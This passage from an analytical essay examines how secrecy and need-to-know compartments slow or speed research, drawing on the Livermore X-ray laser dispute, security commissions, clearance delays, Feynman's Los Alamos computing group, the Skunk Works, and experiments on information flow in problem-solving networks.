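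A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The design then existed mostly on paper. Woodruff drafted another correction, in which he called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely" and warned that at current funding even the original Excalibur would not reach its brightness goal that century. Batzel again preferred that he not send it, this time because it discussed budgets outside the normal channels. Woodruff spent about two hours making his case to Nitze in person but left nothing in writing, and he never met McFarlane.

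In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed CIA director William Casey using test results that the laboratory later found to be incorrect. Wood's briefing was corrected that summer, but Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey. Woodruff resigned as associate director in October.

The auditors found that the laboratory's official spokesmen, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. In January 1984, Woodruff had written that two of Teller's three measurements were "in excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate.

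But GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not try to determine whether either side was correct. If managers and enthusiasts are both too optimistic, comparing their statements will reveal few errors. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that Representative Pete Stark called the report misleading and biased and asked GAO to retract it, and that GAO refused.

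Batzel's own answer in Congress in February 1986 better supports Woodruff's caution. When asked whether there were quantitative data behind the claim about the Soviet missile force, Batzel said there were none at that stage. The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon.

Woodruff had full access and objected within a week, so secrecy did not keep him from seeing the problem. The more likely reason his letters went unsent is that the laboratory wanted support for the laser, and publicly correcting its most famous scientist would have made that support harder to get. Batzel's stated reasons were not absurd, but Teller's written claims received no written answer.

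Secrecy made that silence last longer. A university physicist who disputes a colleague's published result can publish a reply without a director's approval. Woodruff could take his technical objections only to people with clearances, and the most important of those people were hard to reach. Critics outside the laboratory could not check the numbers. Four and a half years after the first letter, the public version of GAO's report still replaced Teller's dates with vague phrases such as "in the foreseeable future".

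Insiders with the right expertise could find an error in a measurement, but they were less able to stop colleagues from promising too much based on it. After a newspaper alleged that a design flaw in the instruments had produced false data, GAO (1986) concluded that there was no such flaw. It also found that Livermore's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of the data and that the laboratory had rearranged some of its equipment as a result.

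### The 1970 task force on secrecy

Teller had known the case against secrecy for years. He was one of nine members of a task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz for the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force warned that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review" (Defense Science Board, 1970). It estimated that the government would benefit from cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent, and argued that officials could then protect the rest more strictly.

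The task force guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for five years on average, but advised against counting on more than one year of secrecy for vital information. Rivals could steal it or discover it independently. Britain and China, for example, had developed hydrogen weapons without long delays, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

The task force based these figures on the judgement of experienced people, not on a sample of secrets. People hear more about secrets that leak than about secrets that hold, so the estimates may be too short. If they are roughly right, the benefits of keeping a research result secret have to outweigh the harm within a few years, and an error that nobody catches can last longer than that.

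The members thought classification was most useful for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and least useful for research and early development. This fits how errors spread, because a wrong result in early research can misdirect all the work that follows, while a production drawing comes after most of the decisions that outside critics could have improved.

They were especially doubtful about special access programs, which they thought were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs". They examined one such program, code-named Eighth Card, and concluded that the government should never have applied special access to it. During the Second World War, they argued, most of the best scientists worked on secret projects full time, so even a restricted program could draw on varied talents. By 1970, many of the most competent people had only a loose connection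 with military research.

As evidence for openness, the task force cited the growth of America's lead in microwave electronics and computing after the government released wartime research in 1946, and faster progress on civilian reactors after declassification in the 1950s. Both fields also attracted money and new customers in those years, so these examples don't show how much openness contributed. It is still striking that a group with so much experience of secret weapons work, including Teller, wanted far less secrecy.

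The task force did allow some secrecy about errors. It said officials should restrict information about serious weaknesses in weapons, particularly before fixing them, but must make sure the restrictions do not prevent people from recognizing or correcting those weaknesses.

### Secret journals and cleared critics

Classified research developed its own substitutes for open criticism. In *Secret Science*, Westwick (2000) describes how the American national laboratories adapted to the Cold War by forming a "classified community" with secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees. These brought scientists from different laboratories together, much as the colloquium at Los Alamos had done within a single laboratory.

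The Atomic Energy Commission's journal *Nuclear Science and Technology* (1955) invited readers to criticize articles and point out discrepancies in data. In one example from the December 1955 issue, R. W. Lamphere of Oak Ridge measured how readily neutrons split uranium-238. Others had already done so, but an independent check seemed advisable. At one neutron energy, the five available measurements ranged from 0.41 to 0.54 barn, the unit physicists use for such probabilities. Lamphere and an earlier report from Los Alamos agreed on the highest figure. At twice that energy, Lamphere's result was well above all the others, which gave readers a discrepancy to investigate.

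However, the journal's editors excluded articles on weapons development and anything that would reveal production rates or costs, because such information circulated only on a need-to-know basis. Some of the most closely guarded work therefore lacked the forum for criticism that the journal gave reactor scientists.

The Pentagon's *Journal of Defense Research*, founded in 1969, covered secret military work and had referees. A report by the Defense Science Board (1985) found that the referees rejected 32 percent of papers, asked for changes to 48 percent and accepted 20 percent unchanged. The journal distributed about 1,200 copies. If one copy in a hundred reached someone who checked a particular result, 12 people would have checked it. If each had a 10 percent chance of spotting a mistake, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 72 percent, compared with 27 percent for three colleagues.

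The same wide circulation nearly got the journal shut down. In 1984 a Pentagon security director complained that its distribution violated the spirit of need-to-know, and a review board recommended closing it. The Defense Science Board replied that scientists working on lasers, for instance, also need to know about other areas of physics and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense kept the journal, which was then the only refereed outlet for classified Pentagon research. The Defense Science Board's panel of defense scientists and engineers had an interest in the outcome, but its argument seems sound, because a secret journal can expose errors only if it reaches people who don't need it for their immediate work.

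Another substitute is to give clearances to outside experts. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government in this way since 1960. Adding one such reviewer can greatly improve the chance of catching an error, as with the specialist in the table, who raises it from 27 to 64 percent. Reviewers whose jobs do not depend on a program may also be more willing to criticize it.

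The X-ray laser had also passed review. In June 1982 its program leader gave a White House panel an estimated date for reaching Excalibur's brightness goal, then eight months later pushed the estimate back by a few years. That delay should have made anyone cautious about later promises. When Woodruff complained, the Department of Energy asked George Dacey, president of the Sandia weapons laboratory, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate. They found that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had presented their views as their own, and Dacey concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority.

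Dacey and Foster knew enough to judge the matter, but they came from the same small community as the people they were judging. A government can choose more independent reviewers, and groups like JASON exist partly to provide them, but it still has to decide whom to ask and what to show them. In open science, a critic nobody thought to invite can read a paper, find the mistake and publish a correction.

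## Delay, lost motivation and lost recruits

Need-to-know rules can slow research even when the right people eventually see everything they need.

### One engineer's wait

An engineer joins the imaginary jet engine laboratory and needs test data that its strictest program keeps in a locked room. The government has to vet her first. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reports that company employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. A Secret clearance, one level lower, takes 197 days, including 117 for the decision.

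Earlier official averages looked better because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) reported averages of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. If both Top Secret averages described the same people, the slowest tenth would have averaged about 585 days. They cover different groups and months, so this is only a rough indication of how long the worst cases take. GAO also found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more, mostly because of a calculation method that officials say they have since corrected.

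According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting can start work before the final decision. That estimate is based on replies from about half the agencies and covers many jobs that involve no secrets. Starting work also doesn't give an engineer access to restricted information.

Vetting helps keep outsiders out, and even an internally open laboratory like Los Alamos needed it. The later steps come from restrictions on sharing information among staff. Apart from the vetting time, the figures in this table are assumptions.

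| Step | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting for a Top Secret clearance | 243 days on average | Once, if the next employer accepts the result |
| Persuading the program that she needs the data | Two weeks | For each compartment |
| A briefing and a secrecy agreement | Two hours | For each compartment |
| Getting in and out of the locked room | 15 minutes | Every visit |
| Retyping results, because the computer inside has no internet connection | 15 minutes | Every visit |

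If the laboratory replaces eight of its 80 engineers each year and each newcomer waits eight months for a clearance, about five engineers are waiting at any time. If they get half as much done as their colleagues, the laboratory loses about 3 percent of its work. Five visits a week to the locked room take an engineer two and a half hours, or about 6 percent of a 40-hour week. If every engineer had to make those visits, the two losses together would slow the laboratory by a factor of about 1.1. The visits would lose the laboratory about twice as much work as the vetting, but official statistics cover only the vetting.

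Government spending totals are unreliable even for the costs they do cover. ISOO, the office that oversees classification, estimated in its *2017 Report to the President* that the government spent $18.39 billion on security classification in fiscal year 2017 and that private contractors spent another $1.49 billion. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gave no total, because the cost data had varied too much from year to year to support reliable conclusions. For clearance investigations alone, agencies reported $1.5 billion in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed or agencies had counted it differently.

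### What the 1994 commission found

At the end of the Cold War, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence asked a commission to review their security rules. The Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994) counted more than 100 special access programs in the Defense Department, many with their own compartments and subcompartments. The intelligence agencies had another 300-plus compartments, down from over 800.

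Each special access program manager could set separate security rules. In one case, two military services and the Department of Energy were working on the same application of a technology. One service classified its program as Top Secret with special access and authorized guards to use deadly force. The other classified its program as Secret, with special access that meant little more than a tight need-to-know list. The Department of Energy treated its program as ordinary Secret information. The three managers knew about each other's programs but refused to agree on a common standard, so at least one was either paying for useless protection or leaving a gap for a spy to exploit.

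Contractors had to follow many such sets of rules at once, some of them contradictory, and often had to protect information more strictly than the government did. One contractor had 200 "sterile" telephones, meant to hide its connection with the government, as well as 173 secure telephones of one kind and 145 of another.

Clearances did not transfer easily either. Agencies applied different standards, and granting a clearance took a few weeks at one agency and months at others. Someone already cleared by one agency could therefore be left waiting while another repeated the vetting.

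Program managers also set arbitrary limits on how many people at each site could have access. One supervisor needed several engineers but had only one authorized place. The supervisor briefed one engineer, assigned a problem to think about, formally withdrew the engineer's access, and then did the same with the next. Several weeks later, the supervisor repeated the process to collect their answers. The whole team learned the secret anyway, but the engineers could not discuss the problem with each other without breaking the rules.

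Delay also affected people who used the results. During the Gulf War, one officer regularly sent two captains to American installations in Europe to get intelligence released from its compartments. They flew back with as much of it as they could carry on paper.

The commission wanted to keep compartments, with one set of rules for ordinary secrets and a stricter set for a small number of specially protected secrets, with access lists based on how many people a job required. But it thought the controls on technology programs were "probably much less costly than the lost opportunities" they caused by holding back outside research that might have helped. It did not estimate those opportunities, and it mostly heard from people who had reason to complain, though the supervisor's workaround is still hard to explain as anything but waste.

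Some of these problems have eased. Officials adopted common standards for compartmented programs in the mid-1990s, and according to the Performance Accountability Council, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) takes about two days to accept someone already vetted elsewhere in the department. But the government now checks cleared people's records continuously, and ClearanceJobs reports industry complaints that one unresolved alert from these checks can block an employee's move to a new contract or special access program, with no reliable date for an answer.

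### Feynman's computing group

The best-known story about lost motivation comes from Los Alamos, where the laboratory's famous openness did not extend to many junior staff. In April 1944 the laboratory received IBM punched-card machines, which companies normally used for accounting, and soon began using them to simulate implosion.

*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) describes the operators as a mix of civilians, members of the Women's Army Corps and soldiers from a special engineering unit. The unit's average score on the Army's classification test was the highest of any unit, and one of its soldiers, John Kemeny, later helped invent the programming language BASIC. Yet the Army told these soldiers nothing about the work, so they punched cards for numbers they didn't understand.

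When Feynman took over, the group had completed three problems in nine months. At Feynman's request, Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for a lecture explaining the purpose of the calculations. Feynman recalled a "complete transformation". The operators realized that they were helping to fight a war, and that a higher pressure in the results meant a bigger explosion. They worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. In the next three months they completed nine problems, nine times the earlier rate.

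Other accounts give smaller increases. Archer also counts three problems a month in the later period (12 between April and July 1945), but puts the earlier rate at just under one a month, so output roughly tripled. In Feynman's own story, a colleague who wanted a quick result pointed out that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, which would make the increase about sixfold. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, which is more than four times faster.

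Archer attributes a major part of the speedup to a new way of using the machines. Each problem was a deck of cards that went through one machine at a time, so most of the machines stood idle. The group began to send two or three decks around at once, in different colors to keep them apart. At best, this would have doubled or tripled output.

| Account | Total increase | Left to explain if two decks at once doubled output | Left to explain if three decks at once tripled output |
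|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman's count | 9 times | 4.5 times | 3 times |
| Feynman's colleague | About 6 times | About 3 times | About 2 times |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Over 4 times | Over 2 times | Over 1.4 times |
| Archer | About 3 times | About 1.5 times | None |

Whatever is left is due to several other changes. None of the operators had used such machines before, so they were still learning for much of the first year. In November 1944 the group started using special multipliers that could handle three numbers at once, and two of the multipliers could also divide. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system but had stopped supervising it. Frankel had become absorbed in making one machine print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had.

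The order of events may not show which of these causes raised the group's output. The new multipliers and the new supervisor were both in place by January, but the group completed nothing in March. If the lecture took place in April, as Archer thinks probable, output jumped only after it. However, Archer seems to have based that date partly on the lack of results in March. If so, the timing cannot also be evidence that the lecture caused the jump.

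It is also unclear who thought of the colored decks. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, credits Feynman, but Archer includes them among the improvements the operators found. If the operators thought of them because they finally understood the work, part of the gain from the new method was also due to the lecture.

Stronger evidence that understanding mattered comes from the weeks before the Trinity test, when Feynman asked the operators to finish one urgent problem faster than seemed possible. He was away for three days after his wife, Arline, died, and came back to find cards of three colors in the machines. With nobody there to suggest it, the operators had found a way to correct mistakes without stopping the work. They had noticed that a wrong number spoiled only the numbers near it in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after that, so they recalculated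 a small deck of about ten cards around each mistake while the full deck of 50 kept moving. The small deck went around faster, caught up and replaced the bad cards. People who saw only meaningless holes in cards would have been much less likely to notice how the errors spread.

A fair guess is that knowing the purpose raised the group's output to between 1.25 and 2 times its earlier level. Keeping the purpose from them would then have slowed their work by the same factor, though this estimate covers only one group. The secrecy also gave little protection. Archer lists about 20 operators, and they were already handling the numbers a spy would have wanted.

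The story applies less well to senior researchers, who usually know what their project is for even when they cannot see other teams' work. It fits the engineers in the 1994 commission's example better, since they heard only enough to answer one question. Managers are also more likely to leave out technicians and support staff, because they can easily assume these workers have nothing to contribute beyond their assigned task.

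### Publishing and pay

Some people avoid secret work altogether. Condon's resignation from Los Alamos is a famous case, but it is weak evidence of how most scientists choose jobs. A scientist who cannot publish gets less recognition and has less to show the next employer. The restriction can also continue after the job ends. At the time of the Joint Security Commission's report, CIA employees had to agree to submit for review anything they planned to disclose that mentioned intelligence data or activities, and the commission worried that such reviews would discourage them from joining public debates.

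Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) estimated how much less scientists are paid in jobs that give them the freedom to publish. Stern used a survey of biologists finishing postdoctoral work and compared different job offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries across people would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Employers that let scientists publish and pursue their own research offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less money. The pattern also held among jobs outside universities.

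If the discount is a fifth, an employer that forbids publication has to pay 25 percent more to make an equally attractive offer. For 80 engineers who would otherwise earn $150,000 each, that comes to $3 million a year. Research slows only if the employer won't pay the extra or if some of the people it wants won't come for any realistic salary.

Scientists differ a great deal in how much they care about publishing. When Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that didn't let them publish, the answers varied widely. A secretive employer can therefore recruit from the people who mind least, but its research could suffer if those people are also less able or less inclined to exchange ideas. The students were answering a hypothetical question,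 while Stern's biologists had real job offers. However, Stern's sample was small and came from one field more than 20 years ago.

Both studies measure the cost of restricting what outsiders can learn. A company that publishes nothing already bears that cost, whether or not it also restricts information internally. Researchers who cannot publish can still win the respect of colleagues who see their work, but need-to-know rules take away that audience too. Neither study shows how much extra pay would make up for this further loss.

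Employers can also lose recruits who have to wait for a clearance. A good candidate facing an eight-month wait may well accept another offer. People who already have clearances can start sooner, but ClearanceJobs describes competition for them as aggressive. An employer that hires only from this group avoids the delay but has far fewer people to choose from.

### Whether secrets bind a group

Secrecy may also make people more committed. People who share a secret may feel trusted and important, and the secret is a sign that their work matters. Slepian and colleagues found that keeping secrets for their organizations tended to make employees feel isolated and stressed, but also gave them a sense of status that made their work feel more meaningful. It is uncertain how far these feelings affect the speed of research.

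The Joint Security Commission noted a widespread belief that agencies created special access programs partly to form a "specialized cadre of experts" and speed up development. But it also mentioned simpler procurement and weaker oversight as motives, and a program with less paperwork may move faster even if its members feel no special loyalty.

The wartime evidence suggests that people become committed when they are told about the work or given a part in it. Feynman's operators worked at a secret laboratory for months without much enthusiasm, then became excited when they learned what their work was for. According to Hawkins, the Los Alamos colloquium had a similar effect. At Chicago, Compton raised morale by giving everyone a turn at shaping or stacking the graphite for the first reactor. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, the physicist John Wheeler recalled that Szilard thought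 this a cheap trick and refused to take part, but that everybody else took some pride in it.

An outer fence can create this feeling in everyone behind it, while internal walls create it in fewer people. In the jet engine laboratory, the ten people on the alloy list may feel honored to be there, but the other 70 engineers know that somebody decided to leave them out.

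## When less communication helps

Some of the fastest engineering projects of the twentieth century were also among the most secret. The usual example is the Skunk Works, the aircraft design group that Clarence "Kelly" Johnson started at Lockheed during the Second World War. If secrecy helped the group work quickly, need-to-know rules might sometimes speed up research, as Groves believed they did, and the slowdown factor would then be below 1.

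### Inside the Skunk Works

In 1943 Johnson's team designed and built the XP-80 jet fighter in 143 days, a week less than the customer allowed. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, the formal contract arrived on 16 October, four months after work began, so about three weeks before it ended. The aircraft first flew in January 1944. The U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it.

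Lockheed Martin still publishes Johnson's list of the group's methods, *Kelly's 14 Rules*. Under these rules, managers must restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual number, and strictly control access by outsiders. The project manager has almost complete control, writes few reports and deals with the military customer every day. None of the 14 rules limits what members of the team may tell each other.

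*Skunk Works*, Ben Rich's memoir of four decades at Lockheed, describes how freely the team talked. Designers spent at least a third of their day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually in the design room, arguing about a drawing. Specialists in weight, structures and flight testing sat two feet apart. In the early days, Johnson, whom Rich succeeded in 1975, did not even stamp classifications on documents, because he thought a stamp made people curious. He just made sure that sensitive papers stayed in the building.

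Like Los Alamos, the Skunk Works guarded its work closely from outsiders but placed few limits on what colleagues could share with each other, so its early record is weak evidence for need-to-know rules among them.

### Stealth before and after the rules tightened

The group's work on stealth is more informative, because the government imposed much stricter rules partway through. The work began with an open publication. In 1975 Denys Overholser, a Lockheed radar specialist, read a forty-page paper by Pyotr Ufimtsev, the chief scientist at a radio engineering institute in Moscow. Ufimtsev had published it nine years earlier, by Rich's account, and the US Air Force had recently translated it. Near the end, Overholser found a way to calculate how much radar energy a wing's surfaces and edges reflect. An engineer could now divide an aircraft into thousands of flat triangles and add up their reflections.

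Overholser asked for six months to write the software, Rich allowed three, and Overholser and a retired colleague finished in five weeks. In September 1975, a model based on the calculations proved a thousand times harder to detect than Lockheed's stealthiest drone. The Soviet Union had given its main rival a decisive idea, which is a fair argument for restricting what outsiders can read. But a Soviet censor could have prevented this only by seeing a military use that most radar engineers had missed. Overholser's specialty was the nose cones that cover an aircraft's radar, so a strict need-to-know list for the shape of a new bomber might well have left him out.

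Secrecy also nearly kept Lockheed out of the government's stealth program. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had invited five other companies to compete. Lockheed had already built aircraft with low radar visibility for the CIA, but these were so secret that few people in the Air Force knew about them. Lockheed heard of the contest only because a friend told one of its employees. Johnson then persuaded the CIA to release the old test results. By that time DARPA had given out all the contest money, so Lockheed entered at its own expense, and won. The same kind of secrecy may have hurt the A-12 Avenger II program a decade later.

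In 1976 the Air Force put the project, code-named Have Blue, under special access rules. Johnson urged Rich to get the rules changed or drop the project, warning that the rules would raise costs by 25 percent and make it nearly impossible to get work done. Rich had to justify each worker's need to know to the Air Force, which rejected some workers without explanation. Nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint, so when one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock the blueprint up. Rich had to memorize the combinations of three safes. The flight test crew had to keep their coffee mugs in a safe between coffee breaks because the mugs showed the aircraft's nose sticking out of a cloud.

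Rich later estimated that classification added "up to 25 percent" to a manufacturer's costs. If all of that were extra working time on tasks that other work had to wait for, the slowdown factor would be up to 1.25. But some of the money went to couriers, alarms and guards, which don't necessarily delay anyone.

The budget for Have Blue suggests that 25 percent may be too high even as an estimate of cost. Before the Air Force tightened the rules, Johnson had estimated that the two aircraft would cost $28 million. An extra 25 percent would have made that $35 million, but Rich gives the actual cost as $30 million, plus about $3 million of equipment from the Air Force. But Johnson may have already allowed for the group's usual security, and Rich obtained important exemptions. Only the few technicians who needed to know the aircraft's radar figures had to undergo the full investigation, which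 took about nine months. Twenty specialists got temporary clearances, and many veterans of earlier projects got waivers. A laboratory without such exemptions would probably have paid more.

### Small teams and distant customers

Even so, General Larry Welch, who managed the Air Force's side of the stealth program, thought that special access helped. He recalled that only five people at the Tactical Air Command's headquarters had access. Once a month he took the decisions that needed approval to William Perry, who ran research at the Pentagon. Because the program was so secret, Welch said, "the bureaucracy was cut out and that made a tremendous difference."

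This benefit is real and could be large. When Lockheed began testing the stealth fighter, the company and the Air Force together had 240 people involved. The B-2 bomber had more than 2,000 Air Force auditors, engineers and other officials at its assembly building, according to Rich, who had lost the competition to build it. But the B-2 had also begun in secret, funded from a hidden part of the Air Force budget. Secrecy gives officials a reason to keep others away from a project, but they can still let in too many of their own people.

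A project can also keep officials away without secrecy. In 1958 the Skunk Works built the first Jetstar, a corporate jet, in eight months with 55 engineers. Six people attended the final inspection of the wooden model. About ten years later the group designed the S-3, a submarine hunter for the Navy, with the same speed and altitude requirements. The Navy sent 300 people to inspect the model, and the project took 27 months. Rich conceded that the S-3 was the more complex aircraft, so the Navy's inspectors don't account for the whole difference. Still, the Jetstar shows that the group could work very quickly on an aircraft that businesses could buy.

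Small teams also have fewer conversations to manage. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

| Arrangement | Possible pairs | Colleagues each person can talk to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people without walls | 4,950 | 99 |
| 100 people in four closed groups of 25 | 1,200 | 24 |
| 25 people without walls | 300 | 24 |
| 10 people without walls | 45 | 9 |

The bottom two rows correspond to Johnson's limits of 25 and 10 percent of normal staff. In a team of 25 people, each person has as few colleagues to consult as in a closed group, but everyone can see the whole project.

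Suppose that keeping up with each permitted colleague takes two minutes a week. In the open organization of 100 people, each person spends 3.3 hours a week keeping up with the other 99, compared with 48 minutes in the closed groups. Closing the groups saves each person two and a half hours a week, enough to lower the slowdown factor to about 0.94 if it does no other harm.

This is probably the strongest argument for Groves's view of compartments, but it assumes that people in an open organization talk to everyone. Allen's research on engineers showed that they mostly talk to people who sit nearby. Permission to read a file takes up nobody's time until somebody opens it. Compartments save time mostly by reducing compulsory meetings and reports, which a manager can cut without restricting access to anything.

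The Skunk Works is also a famous success chosen from many attempts. Rich counted about 55 similar groups in various industries, and nobody has compared them all with ordinary departments. He mentioned one at Ford whose members swore to keep their work secret and produced the 1994 Mustang in 25 percent less time and for 30 percent less money than comparable cars, but managers also left that team mostly alone. Johnson's team was unusually experienced as well. The engineer in charge of the wing on Have Blue had already designed 27 other wings.

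Small teams, talented people and an undemanding customer explain most of the group's speed, so internal secrecy can explain little of it. Rich, who was well placed to know what made the group fast, wanted tight security around the plant but less classification.

### When copying spreads too quickly

A different argument for walls is that people who see each other's results may all choose the same approach too soon. Suppose that several groups in the imaginary jet engine laboratory are designing a turbine blade. Solid blades work fairly well from the start but can't be improved much, while hollow blades fail at first but would eventually be far better. If all the groups see the first results, they may all switch to solid blades. If they can't see each other's results, one group may stick with hollow blades long enough to make them work.

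Researchers often picture such a problem as a landscape in which higher ground represents better solutions. Someone who makes only small improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if there is a higher one further away. If everyone copies the person who is currently highest, they all end up on the same hill.

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching a moderately rugged landscape of this kind. Each simulated person copied their most successful neighbor if that neighbor was doing better, and otherwise tried small changes alone. As *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) recounts, networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run than those that spread it slowly.

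An experiment with people found the opposite. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts put participants into groups of 16 and asked them to search a hidden landscape on a computer for 15 rounds. In each round everyone chose a point, learned its score, and saw the choices and scores of three neighbors. Across the eight networks tested, groups with shorter paths between people scored higher, even though the landscapes had smaller hills that could draw people away from the highest point.

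*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalyzed 232 of these games. Groups earned 4.65 fewer points per choice for each extra step in the average distance between two people, a difference of about 8 points between the fastest and slowest networks. The games used only eight networks, so the evidence is weaker than 232 games suggests. Averaging the games for each network left the result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Everyone had exactly three neighbors in every network, so the experiment tested the effect of how quickly news traveled, not of how many colleagues each person could hear from.

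The two results differ largely because of how people copy. Mason and Watts's participants copied only partly and imprecisely, which preserved some variety. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both results by simulating ten networks and changing only the copying rule. Slow networks performed better when the simulated agents copied the best performer they could see, and fast networks performed better when the agents followed the majority.

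It is less clear whether difficult problems favor slow networks. Mason suspected that slow networks could do better in the long run only on problems where many decent solutions can draw searchers away from the best one. He and colleagues tested simulated searchers and AI systems on problems at three levels of difficulty, and found no sign that slow networks did relatively better on the hardest. But *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which groups with slower networks beat those with faster ones in every trial. This may be because contestants can copy a successful statistical model exactly.

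The experiment with AI systems by He and colleagues also suggests a simpler way to preserve variety. Each group had 16 copies of a language model, and almost every copy made its first guess at the exact center of the map, so the copies began with nearly the same information. Adding one sentence that told each copy to start at a random point raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network made a difference of less than 3. People are less uniform than copies of one model, but a manager can still get much of the benefit of independent work by asking people to start in different places.

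### Working apart, then sharing

The barriers in these experiments mostly delay information. A need-to-know rule can block it for an entire project, so people never get to combine what they learned separately.

In a 2016 study, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd gave groups of the same size a computer task in which participants could build on earlier inventions. Some groups could share everything, while others were only partly connected. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best and soon had similar ideas. The partly connected groups produced more varied solutions and combined them into complex ones that the fully connected groups never found. Sealed compartments keep the pieces of an idea apart, as in the combination model, but too much early contact can stop people from coming up with some of the pieces. Partly connected groups avoid both problems, but only because some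 information still passes between their parts.

How often people are in contact matters too. In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points. Some groups saw each other's answers in every round, some never did, and some did only occasionally. Groups with constant contact had better average answers than groups with none, but found the best route less often. Groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. Each person had time to look for something new and then a chance to learn from the others.

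*Copy or collaborate?* reports a similar finding from a simulation of groups that first work together on new solutions and then copy the best one. Fully connected groups beat groups arranged in a line, on both the best and the average result, as long as they collaborated for at least one round before copying. The useful restriction here was on copying, and talking to more people helped.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested the timing of disclosure in a programming contest on a computational biology problem. Some programmers had to reveal their solutions during the contest, and others only at the end. Early disclosure steered people efficiently toward improving solutions that already worked, but they experimented less and explored a narrower range of methods. A laboratory that already has a promising method might therefore gain most from sharing immediately, while one that doesn't know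 where to look might benefit from waiting a few weeks.

Dividing people into tight groups can reduce the variety of their ideas. *Facts and Figuring* (2014) describes an experiment modeled on the detective game Clue, in which participants searched for facts and proposed theories. Networks made of tight clusters solved the most problems and found more new facts per search. But they produced fewer different theories than networks without clusters, presumably because people inside a cluster heard the same things and agreed with each other. A compartment could have the same effect, since its members see little information from outside it.

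### How narrow the benefit is

Philosophers of science have studied the related risk that a whole field abandons a good idea because of one unlucky experiment. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who choose between methods and learn from their own and their neighbors' results. Under some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the truth, but took longer, when its members knew less about each other's results.

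For example, suppose that a new blade coating is better than the old one, but a short test has a 20 percent chance of suggesting otherwise. If four groups all rely on the first test, there is a 20 percent chance that they all abandon the coating. If each group runs its own test without seeing the others' results, three more tests are needed, but the chance that all four abandon the coating falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

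If a longer test misled only 1 percent of the time, secrecy would reduce the chance of abandoning the coating by at most one percentage point, and would still require three extra tests. An open laboratory could also get most of the protection secrecy offers by repeating every discouraging test before giving up, and everyone could still read all the results.

In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings in models like Zollman's and found that sparse communication improved reliability only in a small range of cases where learning was especially difficult, for instance because there were few scientists, small samples or very little difference between the methods. Outside that range, better-connected communities were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

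Some frontier research probably falls within that range, since experiments can be expensive and the differences between methods small. But Zollman's tradeoff still matters to an organization in a race. The organization might accept a slower search to avoid missing an important idea, but this raises the slowdown factor unless the idea eventually saves more time than the slower search added.

### Parts that fit together

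Walls between teams do less harm when the teams don't need to know much about each other's work. Software engineers have designed programs around this principle since David Parnas published an influential argument for it in 1972. Parnas proposed dividing a program so that each part hides a design decision that is likely to change. Programmers working on other parts need to know only the interface, the agreed description of what goes in and what comes out. Each team can then work independently and change its own part without disturbing the rest.

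In *Design Rules* (2000), the economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied the idea to whole industries, especially computers. Designers first agree on rules that everyone can see, such as how the parts connect. Each team then keeps its other decisions to itself, and can try several versions of its part and choose the best. Several firms can compete to make the same part, as long as it fits.

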